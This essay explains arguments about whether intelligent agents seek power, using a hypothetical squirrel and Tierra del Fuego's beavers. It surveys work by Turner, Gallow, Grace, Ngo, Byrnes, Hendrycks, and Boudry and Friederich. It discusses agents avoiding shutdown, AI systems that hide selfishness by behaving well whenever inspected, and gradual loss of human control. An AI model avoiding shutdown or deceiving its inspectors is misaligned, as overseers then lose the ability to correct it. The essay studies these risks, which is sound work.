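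The story has weaknesses, and Kokotajlo called his own arguments shaky. Breaking into a server is presumably illegal, so a car that wanted to obey the law wouldn't do it. "As fast as possible" is also a poor example of a satiable goal, because a shorter journey is always better. A car told to reach Reno by six o'clock would have much less to gain. But a puncture could still delay it, so besides the deadline it would need a threshold for how sure it must be of arriving on time.

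Economists call an agent that settles for a good enough option a satisficer. A satisficing squirrel might stop looking for improvements once it was 99 percent sure of dinner. This removes its reason to take over the forest but doesn't give it a reason not to. If the first good enough plan it thought of involved taking over the forest, the squirrel could carry it out. To avoid this, it would also need a preference for plans that take little effort or disturb little.

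### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies mathematically how common power-seeking goals are, which can't be established from stories about cars and squirrels. It models the world as a Markov decision process with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, where later rewards may count for less.

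"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Imagine a squirrel choosing between a hollow with one resting place, which it can never leave, and a tree with two. If the value of each place is a random number between 0 and 1, the hollow is worth 1/2 on average. In the tree the squirrel can pick the better place, which is worth 2/3 on average. With three places the average rises to 3/4, and it takes 99 places to reach 0.99. Each extra option adds power, but less than the one before.

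Turner and colleagues then proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. They define "most" in an unusual way, by taking a reward function, swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting versions favour each action.

For example, suppose a very patient agent can end up switched off, in a meadow or in an oak. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the other four favour staying on. With a thousand outcomes and a thousand different rewards, being off gets the highest reward in only one assignment in a thousand. Similarly, most reward functions for the game Pac-Man favour staying alive, because death leads to a single final screen while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open.

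The assumptions matter a good deal for the squirrel. One is that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally, which real agents rarely do. The result about shutdown concerns agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future, while an agent that cares only about the next step may have no tendency to prefer the larger set of options. A squirrel that would be equally well fed in the hollow and the tree has no reason to prefer either, even if most reward functions would make one of them the better choice.

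Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what holds for most reward functions may not hold for the ones designers will choose. Their count treats every swapped version of a reward function equally, though some are more likely than others, and designers usually try to specify good rewards. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they write that the results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

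Thorstad illustrates this gap with two examples. In one, engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but never leave. Because Dreamland offers so many options, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If agents would go in, engineers could easily arrange a shutdown. But a sensible agent might treat counting sheep much like being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

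The other example is a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values produces a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the share of swapped versions that favour crime, but doesn't make this person more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most ways of shuffling the squirrel's wants would produce an animal that wants puddles or gravel, but evolution doesn't shuffle wants that way.

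Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. Clark describes a 2022 result by Turner and Tadepalli that covers many non-optimal decision-makers, and a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramar that considers only goals compatible with an agent's training. An agent that learns one of those goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers Thorstad better than counting every possible goal does, but it is a mathematical argument, not an observation of trained systems.

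### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks what would follow if we knew nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires. He calls the agent Sia and treats her desires as a random draw from all possible ones. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to her from what it would be rational for her to pursue. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her.

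Gallow proves that in any single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more acts, some biases appear, and an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over them, so it tends to fall near the middle, while an act with one certain outcome is more often the best or the worst. The effect can be small. In one example with three acts, the chances of each being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

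When Sia makes a series of choices, Gallow also finds biases towards keeping her desires and towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. The bias towards having more choices may not favour disempowering humanity, since, as Thorstad notes, that could close off options by leaving Sia fewer agents to interact with.

Clark replies that the case for self-protection doesn't need random desires. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely, whatever other goals the agent might have had. That seems right, and it applies to a squirrel that wants to eat next week. But Clark concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. In the inequality, he has shown that Δp is above zero, but the squirrel's behaviour also depends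 on V and C.

### Agents that do not maximise

So far we have assumed that the squirrel weighs probabilities. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether capable agents need to do this. She imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees, from a thermostat, to a system that also opens the windows, to one that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to control the room's temperature. Perfect utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do, so every real agent falls short of it.

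Many useful systems could fall well short of being maximisers. A robot might keep a house tidy by following a huge number of "if this, then that" rules, without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. Grace suspects that buyers would often prefer such systems, much as employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also notes that even a true maximiser may have little reason to control everything if its utility function is easily satisfied or covers only the near future.

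The best reply is Omohundro's point, illustrated by the circular trip, that agents with inconsistent preferences lose out and so have a reason to become more consistent. Grace accepts that this pressure exists, but nobody has measured how strong it is, and an agent that tries to repair its preferences might leave them as inconsistent as before. She also admits that humans are far from perfect maximisers but already seem close enough to be alarming.

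Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, raised a more basic problem in the comments on Ngo's report. Any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. If a squirrel sleeps all day, we can define a function that gives the top score to sleeping all day. So an agent can maximise utility without gathering resources. Omohundro's argument has to be about what most utility functions reward, and Garfinkel compared this with car designs. Most possible designs have no working steering wheel, but people can still build a car with one.

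Matthew Graves answered that the argument is more like aerodynamics, which limits which planes stay in the air, though you can build others. If people or evolution select agents for getting things done, the survivors will tend to have habits that help them do it. This supports much of Omohundro's case, but makes it depend on what selection rewards, which for squirrels has long been burying nuts.

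The 2026 papers attach conditions to the claim. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation could become instrumentally valuable, depending on the system and its constraints, but that not every capable AI must seek power. Clark lists the assumptions behind his version, including that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Some agents can't do this. A squirrel, for example, might have no preference between its nest and the whole forest, and still have none after someone adds a nut to one side. Clark acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply to such agents, and that a leading proposal for AI systems that accept shutdown deliberately builds in such gaps in their preferences.

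Graves also remarked that some systems store their goals as set points, like the temperature on a thermostat, and act only on the difference between the set point and the current reading. This fits hunger particularly well. If the squirrel's hunger works like this, it stops looking for food once its stomach is full. Even if it knew its exact chance of going hungry next March, it might do nothing about it until then.

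## The reply that drives widen as understanding grows

Early humans had much the same drives as other animals, including hunger, sex, status and curiosity. Some of their descendants now build telescopes, fight for empires and worry about the climate in the year 2300. In his 2020 essay, Ngo points out that evolution never significantly favoured people who cared about events centuries later or on the other side of the world. But some people do care about such events, and a few devote their lives to them.

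So far, both sides have assumed that the squirrel keeps wanting the same things as it becomes more intelligent. They disagree about whether power would help it get them. If its drives widened, as human drives seem to have done, the squirrel might find a use for the whole forest even though one meal still satisfied its hunger.

### A million tribes

In the comments on his report, Ngo gives an example of how a drive could widen. Someone's upbringing or ancestry has given them a desire to be the most important person in their tribe, and they then learn that there are a million other tribes. They might still want to be the most important person only in their own tribe, or they might now want to be the most important of everyone they know of. Ngo thinks a concern for "the future" could grow in the same way when someone learns how long the future may be.

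Suppose each tribe has a hundred members and a chief with this desire. Before the discovery, all million chiefs have what they want. Afterwards, they still have it if each cares only about their own tribe, but if each wants to be the most important person anywhere, at most one can be satisfied, and that one has 999,999 rivals to watch. The wider desire still has a ceiling, because nobody can do better than first place, but reaching it takes far more intelligence.

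Garfinkel didn't find it natural to call this generalisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the word should not imply success. How a goal generalises would then mean only what the agent does in situations unlike those it learned from. On this definition, a chief who stays at home has generalised just as much as one who raises an army.

In Kokotajlo's explanation, evolution favoured the chief's ancestors because they became important in their tribes, so the chief inherited some quality that made them important. That quality could be "seeks to become the most important person" or "seeks to become the most important person in their tribe". When there was only one tribe around, both led to the same behaviour, so selection didn't favour one over the other. Kokotajlo thinks which one a person has is basically random, though the wider version is simpler and so perhaps more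 likely.

Tallinn describes a similar case with two artificial agents that learn to leave mazes in which every exit has the same kind of sign. One comes to care about exits and the other about exit signs. Nobody can tell them apart until someone hangs a sign on a blank wall.

Kokotajlo's point about simplicity can be roughly quantified with a common rule from learning theory, which halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra binary digit in its shortest description. If "in their tribe" takes three more digits, the wider version is 2³ = 8 times as likely as the narrow one. But the number of digits depends on which concepts the agent already has. Someone who has only met one tribe may have a simple concept of "us" and no concept of people in general, which would make the narrow version shorter. Similarly, a squirrel could easily have a simple concept of its own nest and only a vague concept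 of nests in general.

If Kokotajlo is right, the chief's motives were wide from the start, and nobody noticed because the chief's world was small. This leaves the first step of the squirrel argument intact, since the new knowledge didn't create a new want. But the third step requires agents whose drives really are narrow, and we can't establish that a squirrel's drives are narrow by watching it in one garden.

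### When small wants merge

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) later described a way in which motives themselves could change. The title refers to an agent learning to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to Newton's mechanics becoming a special case of general relativity. A child who wants to win games may become an adult who wants large-scale achievements, and concern for a few people nearby may extend to many more. Utilitarians go further than most, reducing many moral intuitions to the single aim of maximising welfare.

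Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, an agent's attachment to the values it already has. He worries about an AI that starts with several modest values, such as curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources, and comes to see them all as cases of gaining power over the world. But he expects AI systems to unify their values less than people do, because brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simple values more. Even people feel the urge to unify most strongly about morality, and hardly anyone tries to unify their tastes in food.

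Values can also narrow, which Ngo calls value concretization. Someone who wanted a successful career in general comes to care about one particular ambition, and someone who valued friendship comes to care mainly about a few friends. If an AI has learned to value resources, further training in settings where money is the only resource might leave it valuing only money. More experience can therefore make an agent's goals broader or narrower. A very intelligent squirrel that had lived in one oak for years might come to care only about that oak.

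### What evolution left behind

If drives always merged into the simplest goal that accounted for them, people should by now want inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an animal passes on, counting those it helps its relatives to pass on. Selection for it explains much of why we like sugar, sex and praise. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. People who learn about it now tend to see no fun in pursuing it, and they go on using contraception.

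Yudkowsky explains this by the order in which things evolved. Brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences. An apple tasted good, so the brain only had to find a way to get more apples. It didn't have to work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which keeps the animal alive to mate in spring and have young in summer. When our ancestors became able to plan further ahead, they used that ability to pursue the same rewards. Replacing all those rewards with one overall goal would have required a redesign, which evolution doesn't do.

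Humans have what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge. These give people uses for intelligence however much food they have. So some of what looks like widening in humans may come from drives that were broad to begin with. The squirrel in the argument has no such tastes, so if it learned why its ancestors evolved to bury nuts, it would probably keep burying them as before.

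### How a brain acquires new wants

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, gives a more detailed account of how old drives lead to new wants. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises his view that one part of the brain can learn almost anything, and another, mostly hardwired part determines what it is trained to learn. Byrnes puts the learning part at over 90 percent of the human brain, and thinks it begins life producing nothing useful. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, responds to sugar, pain and cold but doesn't understand concepts like mortgages, and its signals train the learning part. Byrnes suggests that humans and squirrels may have vaguely similar learning systems, which develop differently because humans are rewarded for social status and squirrels for burying nuts in the autumn.

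His main example is a Swedish layer cake called prinsesstårta. Before his first bite, he knew what the cake was but had no strong feelings about it. Then his innate circuits reacted to the taste much more strongly than his brain had predicted. The prediction error trained his brain to attach value to the thought he was having, of eating this cake. Afterwards he found the thought of the cake slightly attractive and a workable plan for getting some more attractive, and he began dropping hints before his birthday. His genes contain no description of the cake, so the new want came from an innate drive and a concept he had learned.

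The same process can turn a means into an end. Byrnes used to take out his phone because he wanted to check Twitter, but after a while he was reaching for it without knowing why.

On this account, greater understanding matters because an agent can only want things it has some concept of. Nobody wants to play football before having some idea of what football is. A squirrel that understood orchards and weather satellites could come to want many more things. But each new want would need the support of an innate reward, and this squirrel gets rewards only from food, warmth, safety and buried nuts.

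Innate rewards can also correct a want that has spread too far. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that an agent that keeps learning usually finds out quickly when it has extended a goal wrongly. If a squirrel's liking for nuts spread to round pebbles, it would bury a few, get no reward and lose interest. Byrnes makes two exceptions. The correction comes too late if the action is irreversible, such as an AI permanently rewriting its own reward system. An agent can also avoid an experience that would change what it wants, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. A squirrel with superhuman intelligence would be much better at both than an ordinary one.

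Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how far human evolution is a guide to AI. Evolution shaped human drives, which then shaped each person's wants. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives directly, which removes one of the two steps where a goal can go wrong. He thinks this is probably better, but that nobody yet knows which drives would be safe.

Others doubt parts of Byrnes's account of the brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject it, because they think evolution built many specialised abilities into the cortex. The essay *social agency* challenges the cake example, arguing that Byrnes had learned from other people to connect thoughts of food with ordering it, and didn't work out a plan from his own model of the world. If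 most human planning is like that, our larger ambitions may come more from society than from anyone's private understanding, and a solitary squirrel would have nobody to learn them from, however intelligent it was.

### Hawkins and the map

Jeff Hawkins, who has written two books on the neocortex, has a similar two-part picture of the brain but draws a more reassuring conclusion. He compares the neocortex, which does most of our reasoning, to a map. People can use a map for good or ill, but a map has no goals of its own. Hawkins therefore expects intelligent machines to have only the motives that people design into them. On this view, a better neocortex would give the squirrel a better map, which it would use to reach the same few places.

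Byrnes agrees that the map has no motives of its own, but he objects that an animal's neocortex always comes attached to drives, and that the same would be true of any machine people wanted to do useful work. The combined behaviour of the map and the drives is therefore what matters. A map doesn't make anyone want to travel, but someone who already wants to visit every town can learn from it that there are ten thousand of them.

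Byrnes also thinks Hawkins is inconsistent. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he criticises Hawkins for tracing urges to the brainstem and higher desires to the neocortex. If the neocortex has no motives, it can't be the source of a desire for justice.

Byrnes himself traces every human desire to innate drives, however indirectly. He offers several reasons in his 2026 update:

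- MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. It wouldn't start fighting for justice.
- Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, as well as others that control aggression.
- According to Hume's law, no collection of facts about how things are can establish how they ought to be. A system that only learned to predict its senses would have facts and nothing else.

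The rodent evidence seems the most useful, because it concerns social motives in real brains. But a mouse's care for its pups is very different from a person's concern for strangers, and Byrnes accepts that the details in humans are still unknown. The MuZero example shows only that one kind of program needs a reward. Some philosophers reject Hume's law.

### Which drives widen

Thirst doesn't seem to widen at all as understanding grows. It depends on the body's need for water, and someone who has drunk enough stops being thirsty, no matter how much they know about where to find more. A rich person may own ten thousand bottles of wine, but not because of thirst. Hunger and the need for warmth are much the same. They depend mainly on the state of the body, so learning about the world does little to increase them.

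Status depends on other people, so learning about more people can give an ambitious person more to do. Curiosity can also grow, because answering one question often raises others.

Of the squirrel's drives, safety is the most likely to grow into a larger goal. An ordinary squirrel runs from cats and hawks, but one that understood the world would also know about diseases, logging plans and asteroids. If its drive is to avoid danger in general, each danger it learns about gives it another problem to solve. But the drive may be only a set of responses to particular sights and sounds. Mice, for instance, seem to have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead. A squirrel with only such responses could know an asteroid was coming and feel no fear.

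Even a drive that widens may not lead an agent to seek control. Kokotajlo imagines breeding an AI for its ability to predict things. At first it might walk into a pitch-black hole, where prediction is easy. He thinks that with enough further selection, it would take over the world and make it simple and predictable. Ngo replied that the outcome depends on the details of training, which might instead produce an AI that wanted to understand the world. Such an AI would have no reason to simplify it. Kokotajlo was not convinced, because planning and resources could also help an AI understand things. Their exchange shows that a small difference in what a drive is about, such as whether it is to predict the world or to understand it, can affect whether an agent seeks control.

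The original squirrel has no curiosity, which may be the least realistic thing about it. Byrnes thinks that a system learning from scratch needs a curiosity drive early on, or it won't learn enough to become generally intelligent. Later it could probably do without one, because it would know from experience that information is useful. So an animal that became brilliant by learning would probably have started with at least one drive that was hard to satisfy. The hypothetical squirrel didn't need such a drive only because we assumed it was intelligent.

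### Brains, language and wealth

Human history is the best evidence that drives can widen, but it doesn't show that intelligence widens them. People had brains about as large as ours for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone founded an empire or a laboratory, so a sudden increase in brain size didn't lead them from local rivalries to plans for whole continents. During that time, knowledge built up from one generation to the next, farming produced enough food to support soldiers and scholars, and writing let people learn about places they would never see.

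A defender of the widening reply can accept all this and still say that understanding is what matters. Humans needed language to find out about the other tribes, but a sufficiently intelligent squirrel might work out for itself that other forests exist. But besides informing people, language gave them an audience, and wealth gave them time and materials for larger projects.

Byrnes's 2025 essay gives reasons to think the audience matters a great deal. He proposes an innate drive called Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when someone they are dealing with seems pleased with them, or when they imagine that a friend or hero would be. For example, an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in fifteen years signs up for a chemistry class. The student has never been a doctor, so the rewards of being one can't have trained this behaviour. Byrnes thinks taking the class feels good now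 because people the student admires would approve of it. Similarly, someone saving for a car can enjoy being a sensible person who saves throughout the three months it takes.

If Byrnes is right, people came to plan further ahead largely because of a social drive, and intelligence alone wouldn't have been enough. In that case, the squirrel could foresee the next fifteen years in detail without feeling any urge to prepare for them. But his evidence is mostly everyday observation. He notes that when people say they took a well-paid job to give the money away, listeners tend to assume they really want the perks and status. This fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most people who take well-paid jobs do want those things.

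In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about other people accidentally taught them to fake empathy better. The psychopaths understood other people's feelings better, but apparently still didn't care about them.

The tribe example also looks less typical when we consider people today. Almost everyone knows there are billions of other people, and very few try to become the most important of them. In the comments on Ngo's report, the philosopher William MacAskill says that most people are motivated mainly to benefit themselves and those closest to them. History records the Macedonians who followed Alexander to India in more detail than those who stayed at home, so we probably overestimate how often ambitions widen.

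Even the human conquest of the world, which Ngo noted took no planning across centuries, may not be an example of ambition widening. A farmer clears one more field, the farmer's children clear the next, and after three hundred years the forest is gone, though none of them need have wanted more than the next field.

An agent might also resist having its drives widened. Byrnes thinks people are fairly relaxed about changes in their values because their friends and heroes often admire such changes. An agent without that social drive would be more like the chess robot that resisted a liking for checkers. A squirrel devoted to burying nuts might avoid astronomy for the same reason, but it could resist only changes that it saw coming. Kokotajlo suggests that the chief's ambition was never limited to the tribe. If the squirrel's desire for safety was likewise never limited to the garden, learning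 about asteroids could lead it to seek protection from them without any change in its motives.

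## How agents with narrow drives can still have large effects

In November 1946 the Argentine navy released 20 Canadian beavers by a lake in Tierra del Fuego, the archipelago at the southern tip of South America. A beaver wants food, safety and somewhere dry to sleep, and presumably no more territory than its own stretch of stream. About 100,000 beavers now live on the islands, and they have built dams in almost every river basin.

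An agent with narrow drives can therefore have large effects without ambitious plans. It might change a great deal by accident, because there are millions like it, or because people use it for their own purposes. Competition might also replace it with a more ambitious successor.

### Twenty beavers

The navy had asked for 50 beavers, hoping to enrich the local wildlife and start a fur trade. National Geographic (2019) adds that Argentina's military wanted to attract more residents to the area. *Origin and History of the Beaver Introduction in South America* (Pietrek and Fasola, 2014) traces the order through old letters, newspapers and a newsreel. Tom Lamb, a bush pilot from Manitoba, had only three or four days of trapping before the water froze and he saw beavers walking over his traps. He delivered 20 and received 13,000 dollars. Many scientists later reported the number ordered, 50, as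 the number delivered.

Growing from 20 beavers to 100,000 takes a little over twelve doublings, which works out to roughly one every six years. When beavers mature, they have to leave their family, and they often look for a new place to build a pond. For *Mapping the status of the North American beaver invasion* (2020), Huertas Herrera, Lencinas and colleagues searched aerial and satellite images of the whole archipelago, which is slightly larger than the Republic of Ireland. They counted 206,203 dams, some of them abandoned, and checks on the ground suggested the count was about 12 percent too low. Most of the dams were in forest, but some were in grassland and tundra.

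Beavers have colonised 98 percent of the watersheds, according to *Equivalent impacts of logging and beaver activities on aboveground carbon stock loss* (Miranda, Hoyos-Santillan and colleagues, 2023). The El Cronista article *En 1946, el castor canadiense llegó una isla de Tierra del Fuego* puts the figure at 95 percent and the economic losses at 66 million US dollars a year.

Miranda and colleagues estimate that beavers destroyed about 19,000 hectares of forest in the Chilean part of the islands between 1986 and 2019, roughly 9 percent of the forest there. An earlier estimate for the Argentine part was 31,476 hectares. The two estimates total about 500 square kilometres, or half a hectare (less than a football pitch) for each beaver now alive.

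Over the same period, loggers cleared about 15,000 hectares on the Chilean side. The forest lost 1.4 million tonnes of carbon to beavers and 1.2 million to logging, so animals that wanted only ponds and branches caused slightly more carbon loss than an industry with roads and machinery. The split is uncertain because the three people who examined sample squares of the images agreed on the cause in only 56 percent of them, and the team used those squares to train the model that classified the rest.

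Much of the damage is due to the environment. Beavers with the same drives and intelligence do less harm in Manitoba. In South America, they have no natural predators like those in Canada, and the trees, according to National Geographic, lack the defences of North American ones.

Most of the harm beavers cause is a side effect of making ponds. Beavers prefer deep, slow water, where they feel safe from predators, according to *Beaver*, a 2020 review. They mostly build dams on small streams that would otherwise be too shallow. The dams flood the land beside the stream, and trees standing in the water die. After the pond drains, a meadow often replaces it, and guanacos (wild relatives of the llama) eat the seedlings that grow there.

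Nobody is sure exactly what a beaver wants when it builds. Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver* describes how the biologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers apart from their parents. They built dams in running water anyway, but only dug burrows in still water. The sound of running water alone was enough to start them building, and they piled mud and sticks over a loudspeaker even when he had buried it in a concrete wall.

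Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, disputes that the sound of water usually triggers dam building. He recorded 27 dams at 17 sites in Poland, and a person could hear the water at only one of those sites. He thinks beavers build mainly to be safe and to reach winter food, and that the sound of water may tell them that a dam has been damaged. Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, studied a single young beaver that tried hard to avoid flowing water but didn't respond systematically to changes in the water level. The drive is modest under either explanation, but what a cleverer beaver would do depends a good deal on which one is right.

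### Small wants in large numbers

Cyanobacteria are single-celled organisms without a nervous system. Well over two billion years ago, their ancestors began to live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, and to release oxygen as waste. For a long time, iron in the sea and volcanic gases absorbed most of the oxygen, but it then began to build up in the air and now makes up about a fifth of the atmosphere. The oxygen poisoned many of the microbes alive at the time and later made animals possible.

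Cyanobacteria transformed the planet with their waste, without any intelligence. But the waste from a single cell is negligible, and the change took enormous numbers of cells and hundreds of millions of years, so it doesn't show that one clever squirrel would transform a planet.

Animals need drives such as sex to reach large numbers, but an AI system wouldn't have to want copies of itself, because people would make them for their usefulness. Farm animals have spread in a similar way. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, puts humans and their livestock at more than 96 percent of the total weight of all mammals. Cows occupy so much land because people like beef and milk, without any plan of their own to displace wild mammals.

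Software can also multiply much faster than cattle. The beavers took most of a human lifetime to go from 20 to 100,000. A program whose number of copies doubled every hour would take a little over twelve hours, if there were enough computers to run them.

Suppose an AI system wants only to finish the task in front of it, and keeps a tenth of its processor free in case the task turns out to be harder than expected. Nobody would notice this in one copy. A hundred million copies would leave the equivalent of ten million processors idle. In general, if each of *n* copies uses an amount *r* of something, together they use

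n × r

A satiable drive puts a ceiling on *r*, but not on *n*. Each copy could be perfectly content while the total kept growing.

Copies also tend to make the same choice at the same time. If a million people each had an AI assistant that wanted only to keep its owner's savings safe, all the assistants might read the same slightly worrying report about a bank and move the money elsewhere at once. The bank would collapse, although a few withdrawals would have done it no harm. Assistants of different designs might have disagreed about the report. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that if essential institutions rely on the same models, their failures may happen together instead of one at a time.

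### Power that people hand over

Ngo lists three ways AI systems could end up with power. They could seek it as a means to something else, seek it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming for it, for instance because people gave it to them. He mostly leaves the third out of his 2020 essay, which is about dangers from what AI systems intend. His example is an agent that trades stocks very well without understanding how this affects society. Its designers built it to accumulate power, in the form of money, but the agent doesn't have that goal itself. Ngo compares this to insects, which keep complex societies going by instinct.

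A superhuman squirrel could be dangerous in a similar way if it had an owner, who might offer it a walnut to open a safe. The squirrel has no use for the safe's contents, but it wants the walnut and has none of the scruples that kept Thorstad from robbing a bank. Because its drives are narrow, the owner could get its help with a little food. A human safe-cracker would probably want a share of the money, and might refuse to help with a murder. The squirrel would stop working once it had eaten enough, but a ruthless owner could keep it hungry.

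An agent with no wants would be even more convenient to direct than one with narrow drives, if it carried out instructions. In both cases, extra intelligence is worth almost nothing to the agent but a great deal to the person directing it. Danger may still require a motive for large plans, but that motive can come from someone else, such as a burglar, a general or a president.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can misuse an AI system that is working exactly as intended, and that this misuse can do severe harm even if the system has little autonomy. Better control over an AI's motives would therefore not prevent misuse, and could help a criminal by making the system more obedient. Preventing misuse depends more on who has access, which requests the system refuses and whether anyone monitors its use.

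People can also hand power to such an agent without anyone meaning harm. A town council might let an AI draw up its bus timetable, then its budget, then its school plans. The AI's only drive is to answer each request correctly. After thirty years, nobody on the council knows how to draw up a budget, and the officials who might have checked the figures have retired without being replaced.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a transfer of authority that gradually weakens people's ability to act for themselves. The transfer becomes permanent only if people lose every realistic way of reversing it. The council would still be in charge if it could reject the AI's budget, buy a different system or train new accountants. But it would have to keep those options open while the AI was doing the job well, when they would look like a waste of money.

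### Breeding a less modest agent

Selection could replace agents that have modest wants with agents that want more, even if no individual agent's wants ever changed. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* that competition will have this effect on AI.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them survive and reproduce. Companies offer different models, each new version inherits much from earlier ones, and the market drops the models that do badly. Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in the paper *The Selfish Machine*, and Boudry (2025) sets out both sides in an essay with the same title.

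Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies and governments to give AI systems more and more control, because anyone who holds back will fall behind. He thinks companies and governments will adopt whichever agents are most effective, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because dogs meet the conditions too. People have bred most dogs to be friendly, and a dog that attacks someone is unlikely to have puppies. Whether selection favors selfishness depends on whether it is blind or someone guides it. In biology, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, AI was still domesticated when Boudry wrote, since people decided which systems to develop and release.

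Boudry also argues that fierce competition between companies doesn't have to produce dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. He adds that even a hostile government would not want an AI that might turn on its makers.

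The two sides therefore disagree about who will really do the selecting and what they will select for. This matters because even a small advantage in being copied compounds over generations. Suppose one AI system in a million has a tendency that makes it leave 10 percent more copies in each generation than the others. If nobody interferes, systems with this tendency will be as common as the rest after about 145 generations, because 1.1^145 is roughly a million.

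Now suppose that breeders inspect every generation and remove a fraction *x* of the systems with the tendency. It stops spreading if

1.1 × (1 − x) ≤ 1

which means that *x* must be at least 1/11, or about 9 percent. Even quite careless breeders could manage that, as long as the tendency is visible. This favours Boudry and Friederich.

The calculation looks worse if the tendency is hard to see. Boudry quotes Darwin as saying that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", while nature can act on every part of an animal. Aggression in a dog is easy to notice, but a deceptive AI may behave perfectly whenever anyone is checking. If it passes every inspection, *x* is zero. Inspections would then remove only the systems that showed their selfishness, so the remaining selfish systems would be the ones that hid it.

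The airline example also depends on who gets hurt. A crash kills the airline's own customers, and everybody hears about it, but an owner may want to buy an AI that cheats other people on the owner's behalf. Domestication seems to protect owners much better than it protects everyone else. Boudry mentions that people have bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their guardians, and that a country might want killer robots as long as they spared their makers.

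Domestication isn't always complete. After thousands of years of breeding, sheep still struggle when someone tries to slaughter them. Boudry would like AI systems to have no instinct for self-preservation at all, like the cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels that has been bred to want to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to diners.

Boudry agrees with Hendrycks in one case, where people let superintelligent systems compete blindly and the most ruthless ones survive and reproduce. The survivors might well want to dominate. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build more robots like themselves. Such competition could arise without anyone intending it, if breeders gradually lost control as AI systems took over more of the work of designing and choosing their successors.

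### Whether more intelligence would make it worse

A more intelligent beaver might do less damage or much more. If Wilsson's beavers mainly wanted the noise of running water to stop, a highly intelligent one could move to a quiet lake or block its ears with mud. If Żurowski is right that beavers want safety, a highly intelligent one might dam the large rivers that ordinary beavers leave alone, or it might dig a burrow that no predator could enter and build no dam.

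A highly intelligent beaver would foresee that flooding kills trees, but it would have a reason to hold back only if losing those trees would affect something it cared about. According to Miranda and colleagues, lenga, the most common tree in the Chilean forests they studied, takes 110 to 170 years to grow a trunk 40 centimetres thick. Few wild beavers live much longer than ten years. A beaver that cared only about its own meals would have no reason to protect a seedling, however well it understood forestry. Foresight leads an agent to reduce its side effects when they would harm something it cares about within the period it plans for.

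When there are many agents, their intelligence can matter very little to their total effect, as it did for cyanobacteria. For AI, more intelligence probably makes the total effect larger, because people will run more copies of a more useful system. A cleverer copy may use less electricity for each task, but people may then give it more tasks. In the bank example, foresight makes things worse, because an assistant that could predict the collapse would withdraw its owner's money sooner. To prevent the collapse, the assistants would have to agree to leave the money in the bank, and each would need a reason to trust the others.

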